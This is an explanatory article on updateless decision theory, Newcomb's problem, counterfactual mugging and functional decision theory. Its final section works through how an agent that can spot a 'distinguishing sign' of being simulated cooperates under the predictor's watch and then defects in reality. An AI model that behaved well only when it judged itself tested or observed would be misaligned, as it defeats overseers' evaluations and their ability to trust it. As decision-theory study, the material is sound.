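# Updateless decision theory and agents that can tell they are being simulated

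## Predictors, simulated copies and the choice of a policy

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), a rational agent should follow whichever rule of action was best by its prior beliefs, regardless of what it has observed since. UDT differs most visibly from its rivals in decision problems that contain a predictor, often called Omega or the Demon, which forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. Some predictors make the forecast by running a copy of the agent and watching what the copy chooses. Whether the copy can notice that it is a copy, and what it does if it notices, affects both how good the forecast is and how well the agent fares.

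### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and that the predictor is usually right.

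| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Newcomb's problem needs careful conditions to keep it from becoming an easier problem, and *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists them. The predictor can't see the future. It fills the boxes before the agent starts deliberating, and the agent then has ample time to think. The agent cares only about the money from this one episode, and nothing it knows about itself should change its estimate of how likely the forecast is to match its choice.

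The argument for taking both boxes considers each possible state of the opaque box. If it contains the million, two-boxing gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing gets $1,000 instead of nothing. Scientific American (1974) describes a version in which other people can see into the opaque box from the far side. If one of them is a friend of the agent, the friend will hope that the agent takes both boxes, whatever the opaque box contains.

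The argument for taking one box is based on the predictor's record. Agents who take one box mostly leave with a million, and agents who take both mostly leave with a thousand. Many of the magazine's readers objected that the column-by-column argument assumes that the contents of the box are probabilistically independent of the choice, which they aren't.

That objection has some force, because column-by-column reasoning can go wrong in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he therefore shouldn't study. The two-boxer can reply that the student is wrong because studying causes passing, whereas taking one box doesn't cause the million to be there. So the disagreement is about whether a good outcome counts in favor of an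 act that indicates it but doesn't cause it.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives the credit. An agent should choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected utility:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here A is an act, S ranges over the possible states of the world (in this case, the two forecasts), u is the utility of the outcome, and P(S | A) is the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, which is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxing then has an expected value of R × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. At R = 0.9, these are $900,000 and $101,000.

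Causal decision theory (CDT) withholds the credit. An agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

The states are now ones the act can't influence, so their probabilities are the same whichever act the agent considers. If the agent thinks the box is full with probability f, one-boxing is worth f × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever f is. The predictor's accuracy therefore doesn't affect the comparison.

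The two theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Lewis (1979) showed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that EDT favours one-boxing once the average estimated reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With these sums, the threshold is 0.5005. Lewis himself would take the thousand no matter how reliable the predictor was. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal disagrees, and thinks many would still take only one.

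Philosophers haven't settled it either. The wiki article *Newcomb's problem* reports that in a 2020 survey of professionals, 39.0% favored taking two boxes and 31.2% favored taking one.

### The better act and the better policy

One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Causalists usually reply that Newcomb's problem is an odd situation that rewards irrationality, and that the two-boxer did as well as anyone could with the boxes in front of him. This is a fair reply about the act, but it involves a concession, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes explicit: a causal decision theorist can agree that it makes sense to turn oneself into a one-boxer ahead of time, and still call one-boxing irrational when the moment comes.

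The causalist is now evaluating something close to a *policy* rather than an act. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation the agent could make. In the standard problem every agent observes the same two boxes, so a policy reduces to a single number p, the probability of taking only one box. The *ex ante optimal* policy is the one with the highest expected utility, judged before the agent observes anything.

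In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is only 75% accurate. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent one-boxes and 0.25 if the agent two-boxes, so always one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and always two-boxing $251,000. They suggest the predictor could get these odds by tossing a coin. On heads, it fills the box with probability 0.5; on tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent one-boxes.

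Now let the agent mix, taking one box with probability p. The opaque box is full with probability 1/4 + p/2, and the agent collects the extra thousand with probability 1 − p. The policy is worth

$1,000,000 × (1/4 + p/2) + $1,000 × (1 − p) = $251,000 + $499,000 × p

which climbs all the way to p = 1. The slope has two parts. Raising p adds money at a rate of $500,000 through the chance that the predictor fills the box, and loses it at a rate of $1,000 through the clear box the agent leaves behind. Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, the first part is over and done with. Only the $1,000 remains for the act to win or lose. So one-boxing is the better policy and two-boxing is, causally speaking, the better act, and there's no contradiction in saying both. The dispute is over which of them the agent should listen to while standing in front of the boxes. UDT sides with the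 policy.

The policy that CDT favours depends on when the agent chooses it, though. Suppose the predictor made its forecast from the agent's DNA at birth. An adult who adopts a policy of one-boxing can't causally influence that forecast, so CDT favours two-boxing even as a policy, from any standpoint after the agent's birth. Cooper and colleagues point this out and then use an evidential notion of ex ante optimality, under which the agent's policy counts as evidence about the forecast however the predictor made it. By that standard, one-boxing is optimal in the DNA case too, provided the forecast is accurate enough. From here on, "ex ante optimal" has this evidential sense.

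### How the predictor knows

The DNA example shows that the predictor's method can matter. There are at least three methods worth keeping apart.

A predictor can work from traits. Neal imagines one that sorts people into categories by ordinary observation and looks up what most people in each category have done before. This would take money and a willingness to bend ethical rules, but no futuristic technology. However, people may be able to infer what has been predicted about them. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates overwhelmingly favour taking both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so she no longer faces Newcomb's problem. Neal also doubts that predictions from traits could ever reach accuracy like 99.99%, since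 some people's choices will depend on whether they happen to recall a certain memory, or whether a pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation.

If the agent is a computer program, or enough like one, a predictor can instead analyse the program. In the simplest case, the program's last line returns "one box" whatever came before, so anyone who reads that line knows the answer without running anything. With a more complex program, the predictor would need a proof but still wouldn't have to run the program, just as one can show that a long product is even without multiplying it out. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Newcomb's Problem*, some theorists treat the output of the agent's algorithm as a logical fact that affects both the forecast and the act, and they have the agent decide as though it were choosing that fact.

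The predictor can also run a copy of the agent. Lewis called simulation the "potentially predictive process par excellence". The predictor makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the predicament, and sees whether it takes the thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper. Even a poor replica might serve, because the threshold of reliability is so low. A replica of a human being good enough for near-perfect forecasts is far beyond present technology and may be impossible, but Neal notes that ordinary digital computers make it easy to duplicate a program's state and run the duplicate in the same artificial surroundings.

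There is no sharp line between analyzing a program and copying it. By Lewis's standard, someone who traces a program's every step with a pencil has made a replica on paper, while someone who proves a theorem about its output has not. But the clear cases are easy to tell apart, because neither a table of other people's choices nor a proof deliberates. Only a copy goes through the agent's reasoning, so only running a copy creates something that might examine its surroundings and wonder whether it is a simulation.

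Cooper and colleagues suggest a more radical view. If something is bound to act exactly as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as an exact copy of itself, even if it is only a forecast made without any simulation. That could be right as a rule for assigning probabilities. However, a statistical table can't see anything, and what a copy can see matters in what follows.

### Real agents, simulated agents and the signs that tell them apart

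Here, the *real agent* is the one whose choice takes effect in the world, and the *simulated agent* is the copy that the predictor runs to forecast that choice. If the copy is faithful, both agents see two boxes and remember the same life, and neither can tell which one it is.

The agent may know the whole set-up, including that one agent is real and the other simulated, but it lacks a *self-locating belief*, a belief about which of several agents or moments in the world is its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates this with Lewis's example of two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every fact about their world, but neither knows which god he is.

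Not knowing whether one is simulated can change what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. In the simplest version, given by Cooper and colleagues, the predictor always simulates the agent, and the agent thinks it equally likely that it is real or simulated. One-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million if the agent is simulated, and forfeits $1,000 if it is real. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so a causal decision theorist can take one box. This result depends on the simulated agent caring about money that only the real agent will spend.

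It also assumes that the agent can't tell whether it is being simulated. Suppose the clock on the wall has stopped in the predictor's simulation of the room but is running in the real room. The stopped clock is a *distinguishing sign*, meaning any observation or memory that the simulated agent has and the real agent lacks, or the reverse. The agent now has two possible observations, and a policy can assign a different action to each. If the agent knows what the stopped clock means, and the predictor forecasts whatever its copy of the agent does, one-boxing in both rooms still brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing in both still brings $1,000. But the agent can now also get $1,001,000 by taking one box when the clock has stopped and both when it is running. The reverse policy, taking both boxes when the clock has stopped and one when it is running, brings nothing.

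The $1,001,000 policy is a way of cheating. The agent behaves well in the simulation, where the predictor is watching, and then *defects* in reality, meaning it does what the predictor meant to discourage. Here that is taking both boxes; in other problems it is refusing to pay or betraying a partner. The agent is better off for defecting, and the failure is the predictor's, because it paid out $1 million on a false forecast.

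A distinguishing sign can also hurt the agent. A simulated agent that sees the stopped clock might reason that nothing in the room is real and the money can't buy anything, so it might as well take both boxes or pick at random. The predictor sees this and leaves the real box empty. The real agent then loses up to a million dollars because its copy thought the choice was unimportant.

An agent can lose in this way even without a clock. Neal considers a simulated participant who expects to vanish right after choosing and so doesn't care what the real one receives, though he finds such indifference bizarre because the two have nearly the same thoughts. An agent with that attitude who doesn't know which of the two it is should choose as if it were real, since otherwise nothing it cares about is at stake. If it follows CDT, it will then take both boxes, in the simulation as well as in reality,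 and receive $1,000. An agent can also feel sure that it is only the simulation when it is not, and so treat a choice with real boxes as a rehearsal.

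## How updateless decision theory treats a simulation of the agent

UDT began as a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm can read its own source code and receives as input a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data. It returns an output string, which is its decision. Dai then asks what happens if it returns one string instead of another.

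Some consequences of the choice are not physical. Any program that calls the algorithm as a subroutine with that input will receive that output, and someone who knows the rest of the program can trace what it does next. Dai calls these computational consequences. The choice also has consequences for programs that never call the algorithm. Suppose another subroutine always returns the same output as the algorithm given the same input, or just the first bit of that output. Then whatever fixes the algorithm's output also fixes the subroutine's. Dai calls this wider class logical consequences.

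Updateless decision theory also represents the physical world as a program, possibly a very long one, that calls the agent's algorithm at some point in its run. The agent's preferences about the world become preferences about how this program runs, though Dai leaves open how to translate one into the other. A real agent standing in front of two boxes is one call to the algorithm. The predictor's computer is part of the world, so when the predictor runs a copy of the agent, the world program makes another call to the same algorithm.

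### Newcomb's problem as a program with two calls

Here is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs one faithful copy:

```
def world():
    # the predictor runs its copy of the agent
    if agent("two boxes") == "take one":
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    # the real agent chooses
    if agent("two boxes") == "take one":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
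```

Both calls pass the same input because the copy is faithful. The algorithm is deterministic, so it returns the same output both times, which leaves two cases. If it returns "take one", the predictor fills the opaque box after the first call, and the agent collects $1,000,000 after the second. If it returns "take both", the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the agent collects $1,000, which is $999,000 less. The other two outcomes in Newcomb's table, $1,001,000 and nothing, cannot occur because they would require the two calls to return different outputs.

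That calculation does not depend on whether the agent is the first call or the second. Cooper and colleagues' causal argument for taking one box requires a probability of being the simulated agent, which may change with details such as how many copies the predictor runs. If the predictor runs three copies and goes by the majority, the UDT agent's problem has two more calls but the same two payoffs.

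The causal argument also works only if the simulated agent cares about money that only the real agent will spend. In Dai's set-up it does, because the utility function applies to the run of the whole program and not to what happens at one call. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) summarizes the resulting attitude as "You're all your copies at once."

A causalist can object that writing the program this way assumes an answer to the dispute. The same algorithm appears in both places, but one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether the forecast depends on the choice in any way that should matter. The program is easy to defend for a predictor that simulates, since that predictor does execute the agent's code. For a predictor that looks up what other philosophy students have done, the first half of the program would contain a table and no call to the agent. The agent's output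 would then affect only the second half, and on Dai's way of tracing consequences the agent should take both boxes. The predictor that reads the agent's DNA is harder to classify. It doesn't run the algorithm, but it does examine something that helped to produce it, and the program can't be written until somebody decides how to represent that connection.

### The policy rule

Usually the agent doesn't know which program is the real world. UDT tells it to choose the policy π that maximises

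EU(π) = Σ P(w) × u(w, π)

where w ranges over the possible worlds, P(w) is the prior probability of each, and u(w, π) is the utility of the way that world runs if every call to the agent's algorithm follows π.

Applied to Cooper and colleagues' 75%-accurate predictor, which simulates the agent only half the time, the rule gives these values:

| World | Prior probability | Policy: take one | Policy: take both |
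|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor simulates the agent | 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Predictor fills the box at random | 0.25 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor leaves the box empty at random | 0.25 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Expected value | | $750,000 | $251,000 |

The first of these worlds contains two calls to the algorithm, and the others contain one each. An agent calculating the probability that it is real would have to decide whether a world with two calls should count double. The policy rule weights each world only by its prior probability, regardless of how many copies of the agent it contains.

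The agent may also be unsure how a program will run even if it knows its own output, because it can't follow every step. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out Dai's original version with this uncertainty included. Let E be a possible history of all the programs the agent cares about, and let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that the programs would run that way if the algorithm returned output Y on input X. The agent then picks the Y with the highest value of

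EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Dai's name for M is "mathematical intuition", and he treats it as a stand-in for a theory that nobody has yet worked out.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts this with CDT and EDT, which both pick the best act according to the agent's posterior beliefs, those it holds after observing. A UDT agent uses its observation only to find the right calls. It doesn't rule out worlds that the observation contradicts or rescale the probabilities of the rest.

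The agent still responds to evidence, as another of Dai's examples shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the proportion of red balls left in the urn. That is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and zero once all five are out. An ordinary Bayesian would say the same. The UDT agent gives these answers because what it says after seeing a red ball first affects its score only in the runs where a red ball came first, so it can ignore the other runs without treating them as impossible.

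This shortcut can fail when there is a predictor, because the agent's response to one observation may affect worlds where the real agent never makes that observation. A UDT agent still counts those worlds when it chooses.

### Choosing the whole map at once

Dai's first version of the theory picks an output for the input the agent has received. In 2010 he found a case where that goes wrong. A predictor has copied the agent and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing otherwise.

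Copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about the algorithm's output on input 2. Suppose it implies that copy 2 also chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B would imply that copy 2 chooses B, so copy 1 expects $0 either way, which can't be right when $10 is available. Suppose instead that choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B. By the same symmetry, choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Copy 1 now expects $10 either way and might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A.

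The corrected version, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first. It compares complete maps from inputs to outputs:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two maps tie for best. The algorithm breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as choosing the map listed first, and only then applies that map to the number it has seen. Both copies run the same code, so they choose the same map, and copy 1 answers A while copy 2 answers B. In McAllister's notation, the mathematical intuition becomes M(f, E), the probability of history E if the algorithm implements the map f, and the agent chooses the map f that maximises Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

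The first version would answer correctly if someone gave it a mathematical intuition that happened to break the symmetry in the right way, but only because whoever chose the intuition had already done the coordinating.

The improvement in UDT1.1 requires more computation. With two acts and n possible observations, the agent has 2ⁿ maps from observations to acts to compare, which is more than a million for twenty observations. But McAllister notes that the comparison doesn't depend on the input, so the agent could do it once and remember the best map.

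In the two-call program, the old and new versions give the same answer because both calls pass the same input. The versions can differ when a copy sees something the real agent doesn't. The program then passes two different inputs, and the agent's best response to one may depend on how it responds to the other.

### Paying up after the coin has fallen

An agent that follows UDT can knowingly end up poorer in the case that best separates the theory from its rivals, whereas one-boxers in Newcomb's problem end up rich. The case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A trustworthy predictor tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. Had the coin come up heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

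Dai wrote this case as a program too. With Nesov's coin and a predictor that simulates, it looks like this:

```
def world(coin):
    if coin == "tails":
        # the real agent decides whether to pay
        if agent("tails") == "pay":
            return -100
        else:
            return 0
    if coin == "heads":
        # the predictor runs its copy on the other outcome
        if agent("tails") == "pay":
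            return 10000
        else:
            return 0
```

The paying policy has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the refusing policy has an expected value of $0. Paying can be better even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor forecasts correctly with probability r whatever the agent's policy, paying is worth $5,000 × r − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − r), so paying is better when r exceeds 0.505.

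According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the agent should keep the money under both CDT and EDT. Under CDT, this is because paying causes nothing except the loss of $100. EDT also gives a different answer from UDT here, although the two agree about Newcomb's problem. Once the agent has seen the coin land tails, its willingness to pay is no evidence that it will receive the $10,000, which was on offer only if the coin landed heads.

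If the predictor works by simulation, a causal decision theorist may have a reason to pay. When the coin lands heads, the predictor has to show its copy of the agent a coin that falsely appears to have landed tails. An agent that sees tails could therefore be the real agent in the tails world or the copy in the heads world. If it gives each a probability of one half, and cares about the real agent's money in both, then paying has an expected causal benefit of $4,950, the same figure as before. But this reasoning requires a copy, and Nesov stipulates only that the predictor can work out what the agent would have done. If the predictor does so by proving a theorem about the agent's program, there is no copy that the agent could be, and a CDT agent again refuses to pay. A UDT agent pays in both cases, because its algorithm's output determines what the predictor can prove, just as it determines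 the result of a simulation.

### "But the coin came up tails"

The obvious objection to paying the $100 is that the agent already knows how the coin landed, so it is no longer gambling, and paying does no good to anyone it will ever meet. Nesov rules out the usual reasons to pay. The agent hears about the deal only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract binding itself to pay. It will never meet the predictor again, so paying cannot earn it a reputation. The coin is also deterministic, so it lands the same way in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse, and almost no branch contains another self who gets the $10,000.

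cousin_it answers that an agent following UDT doesn't even notice that it "is" in the tails world. There are two worlds, with weights that never change, and the agent's decision has consequences in both. This is accurate as an account of how the theory works, but it won't move someone who thinks that the weights should change when the coin lands.

A reader of Nesov's post tried to give a better argument for paying by supposing that the coin lands heads and the predictor says it withheld $10,000 because the agent, when simulated, refused to pay. Anyone would then wish to be the sort of agent who pays on tails, the reader argued, and anyone who wants to be that sort of agent should pay when tails comes up. Another reader replied that he had already lost the coin toss, and that paying now couldn't raise his chance of getting $10,000. They disagreed because the first reader was assessing a policy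 and the second a single act, as also happens in the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

In a symmetrical version of the problem, nobody loses by paying. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then hands over $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other outcome. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, while one that always refuses ends up with nothing. So an agent that considers only the world it is in can end up poorer in every world. This doesn't prove that Nesov's agent should pay, because that agent does lose $100 on tails, but it makes it harder to dismiss the other world as irrelevant to the agent.

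An agent that ignores an observation can also end up refusing to pay. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market and a researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code. The researcher has a computer virus that will crash the market, costing each of them at least $150 million, unless the agent wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher doesn't release the virus and the agent loses nothing.

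However, UDT's advice is only as good as the prior. Another reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, a second predictor that gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would refuse to pay the first one. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega, and 1 − p the probability of meeting Nesov's predictor. The paying policy is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the refusing policy is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Some readers answered that No-mega is no longer a serious possibility once the agent has met Nesov's predictor, but an updateless agent can't use this argument because it requires updating. It can argue instead that, before anything happened, it had no more reason to expect No-mega than to expect a third predictor who rewards paying, and that the two cancel out. This is plausible enough for imaginary predictors, but relying on the prior means that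 an agent with a strange one will keep acting on it whatever it sees.

According to LessWrong, a UDT agent is meant to behave as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts this behaviour but proposes a different reason for it, which is that an agent that pays is cooperating with its past self. This reason comes from outside decision theory and is to be weighed alongside other considerations. The explanation will appeal to people who find it absurd to call the payment the rational way to get money. It is harder to apply to Nesov's agent, whose past self had never heard of the deal and asked for nothing.

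### What if a fixed algorithm gave a different output?

In the programs above, someone outside the program could try out different outputs by filling in "take one" and then "take both" by hand. The agent isn't outside its own program. Its algorithm is fixed, so its output on a given input is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. If that output is "take one", then "the algorithm returns 'take both'" is mathematically false. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a falsehood together with the facts that refute it, so one could prove that if the agent took both boxes, the opaque box would hold a million dollars, and also that it would be empty.

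This is the problem of *logical counterfactuals*, which is how to say what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. Probability theory doesn't immediately solve it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if the agent knows its world well enough to be certain what it will do, then every other act has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. They don't think adding a little randomness is enough. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take a bad act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays scramble its circuits. Conditional on taking the best act, it has been hit by cosmic rays and should pay a lot for a repair, so the best act may look worse than the bad one. The conditional probabilities are now defined, but they depend on what might cause the act, when the agent needs to know what the act would lead to.

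Dai's "mathematical intuition" is a placeholder for the missing theory. The gap matters little when the predictor runs the agent's own code, because anyone can see from the program where the output goes. It matters more when the agent must judge how much an unfamiliar forecasting method depends on the agent's output, or when the agent can out-think the predictor.

In a problem called "agent simulates predictor", the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can work out the forecast for itself. Dai explained why UDT1.1 does badly here in a comment on cousin_it's post, thirteen years after the post appeared. UDT1.1 ignores what it learns about coin flips but still updates on logical facts. It will simulate the predictor, treat the forecast as fixed, and conclude that taking both boxes is better whatever the forecast was. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything,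 so it forecasts two boxes and the agent gets $1,000. Making the agent updateless about logical facts too seems the obvious solution, but Dai still regards how to do this without causing trouble elsewhere as an open problem.

### Functional decision theory

While Dai was developing UDT, Eliezer Yudkowsky was working on a similar idea that he called timeless decision theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he summarized it in one sentence, saying that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of an abstract computation. Timeless decision theory grew into functional decision theory (FDT). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents FDT as a rival to both CDT and EDT, and names Dai's 2009 post among several earlier works with similar ideas.

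An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The same function can be computed in more than one place. A calculator in London and a calculator in Tokyo will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two calculators *subjunctively depend* on the same function, and that an agent and an accurate simulation of it do too. So when an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem imagines taking both boxes, it imagines that the simulated agent also takes both and that the opaque box is therefore empty, and it takes only the opaque box.

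So far this restates Dai's two-call program. The comparison with EDT is clearer in a problem without a predictor. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision function, so its decision doesn't affect whether it has the lesion. In Dai's terms, the part of the program that produces the lesion never calls the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage of FDT that an agent following a single rule both smokes and takes one box.

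FDT and UDT therefore agree about faithful simulations, but they differ over how to handle logical counterfactuals. CDT can use a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It cuts the arrows that lead into the agent's act, sets the act and follows the arrows onward. FDT does something similar, but it sets the output of the decision function, which has arrows to both the act and the forecast. Soares, whom LessWrong quotes, says that Dai doesn't endorse this and is holding out for a method closer to EDT. Under that method, the agent would be uncertain about its own output, as one might be about a distant digit of π, and would look at what else is probable given each possible output.

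FDT needs someone to specify where the arrows in its diagrams go, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that anyone has. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) objects that FDT has the agent suppose a mathematical falsehood without explaining how to compute what would happen under it, and suggests supposing something that could have been true instead. Schwarz also rejects FDT's standard of success. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, almost everyone who takes one box becomes a millionaire, but Schwarz thinks taking both is the rational choice because it is guaranteed to bring $1,000 more.

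Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the general charge that such problems reward irrationality. They agree that a predictor could reward people for always choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and that this would be no argument for choosing alphabetically. But Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision. This answers the charge that the game is rigged against a particular theory, but not Schwarz's first complaint, which is about how their theory arrives at its verdicts.

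The complaint still stands. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes logical counterfactuals as "not yet mathematically well-defined" and does without them. Its agent has a Bayesian model of a universe that contains the agent, and conditions that model on each act it might take. The agent behaves as if its choice decided which universe it lives in, including which policy it is running, so it can take account of other agents that resemble it. This resembles what Soares says Dai is waiting for. However, the paper classes its method as a form of EDT, and an ordinary EDT agent that has seen the coin land tails keeps its $100. Conditioning might replace the logical counterfactuals in UDT, but the agent would still need a separate reason to act on its prior beliefs after the coin has landed.

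## What changes when the agent can tell that it is simulated

When the predictor's copy is faithful, both calls to the agent's algorithm pass the same input, so the two answers have to match. A distinguishing sign removes that restriction. Take the clock that has stopped in the simulated room and is running in the real one, and suppose that the sign is perfectly reliable and the agent knows what it means. Newcomb's problem then looks like this:

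```
def world():
    # the predictor runs its copy of the agent
    if agent("clock stopped") == "take one":
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    # the real agent chooses
    if agent("clock running") == "take one":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

Only the inputs differ from the earlier program, but the agent can now choose its two outputs separately. That gives it four policies:

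| Choice when simulated | Choice when real | Real agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 |

### Which policy the agent should choose

Taking one box in the simulation adds $1,000,000 to the payoff, and taking both in reality adds $1,000, regardless of the other choice. An updateless agent that values only real money therefore takes one box when the clock has stopped and both when it is running. UDT requires this defection in reality because the policy has the highest expected utility by the agent's prior beliefs. The agent took one box in the original problem only because its copy would give the same answer, whereas here the two can choose differently.

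CDT gives the same advice here. An agent that can see the clock knows whether it is the copy or the real agent, so it doesn't have to average what one-boxing would gain as the copy and lose in reality, as an agent unsure of its role would. If it cares about the real agent's money, it takes one box as the copy, because that causes the predictor to fill the real box. In reality it takes both boxes, because its choice can't affect what the predictor put in.

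An EDT agent that sees the running clock may still take only one box, because taking both could be evidence that its copy also took both in the room where the clock had stopped. Even a weak correlation between the two choices is enough. The extra $1,000 is a thousandth of the million, so the agent will take one box if it thinks doing so makes a full box more than 0.1 percentage points more likely. Dai's first version of UDT could go wrong in a similar way, but UDT1.1 compares whole policies, so it finds the $1,001,000 policy directly.

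An agent can also recognise the simulation perfectly and still do badly. If it takes both boxes when it is the copy, because simulated money is worthless, it is following one of the last two policies in the table, and the real agent gets $1,000 at best. An agent that ignores the clock and always takes one box gets $1,000,000. Using the clock to take one box in the simulation and both in reality earns $1,000 more than that, while taking both boxes in the simulation earns at least $999,000 less.

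The sign doesn't have to be an extra object in the room. In the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the predictor has to decide whether to show its copy a full box or an empty one. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* compares four kinds of agent: a one-boxer, a two-boxer, a "conformist" that takes one box if it sees the million and both if it doesn't, and a "rebel" that does the reverse. If the predictor fills the real box whenever its copy takes only one, the real agents receive these amounts:

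| Agent | Predictor shows its copy a full box | Predictor shows its copy an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | $0 | $1,001,000 |

When the rebel's copy sees an empty box, it takes only that box, so the predictor fills the real one. The real rebel then sees the million, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. With this predictor, a rebel sees an empty box only when it is the copy, so it can infer from an empty box that it is being simulated. A conformist can't infer this, because it sees an empty box both as the copy and in reality. An agent's policy can therefore affect which observations distinguish the copy from the real agent.

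Rebelling is risky if the agent doesn't know what the predictor shows its copy. If the predictor shows the copy an empty box with probability t, the rebel expects t × $1,001,000. The rebel does better than the one-boxer only if t is above about 0.999.

### An opponent that copies the simulated move

In Newcomb's problem, the agent gains only 0.1% by cheating. It can gain far more in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

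Let the opponent run the agent once, watch what the copy does, and make the same move. If the agent can't tell the simulation from reality, it gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so an updateless agent cooperates. If it has a reliable sign, it has four policies again:

| Agent's simulated move | Agent's real move | Agent gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
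| Cooperate | Defect | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

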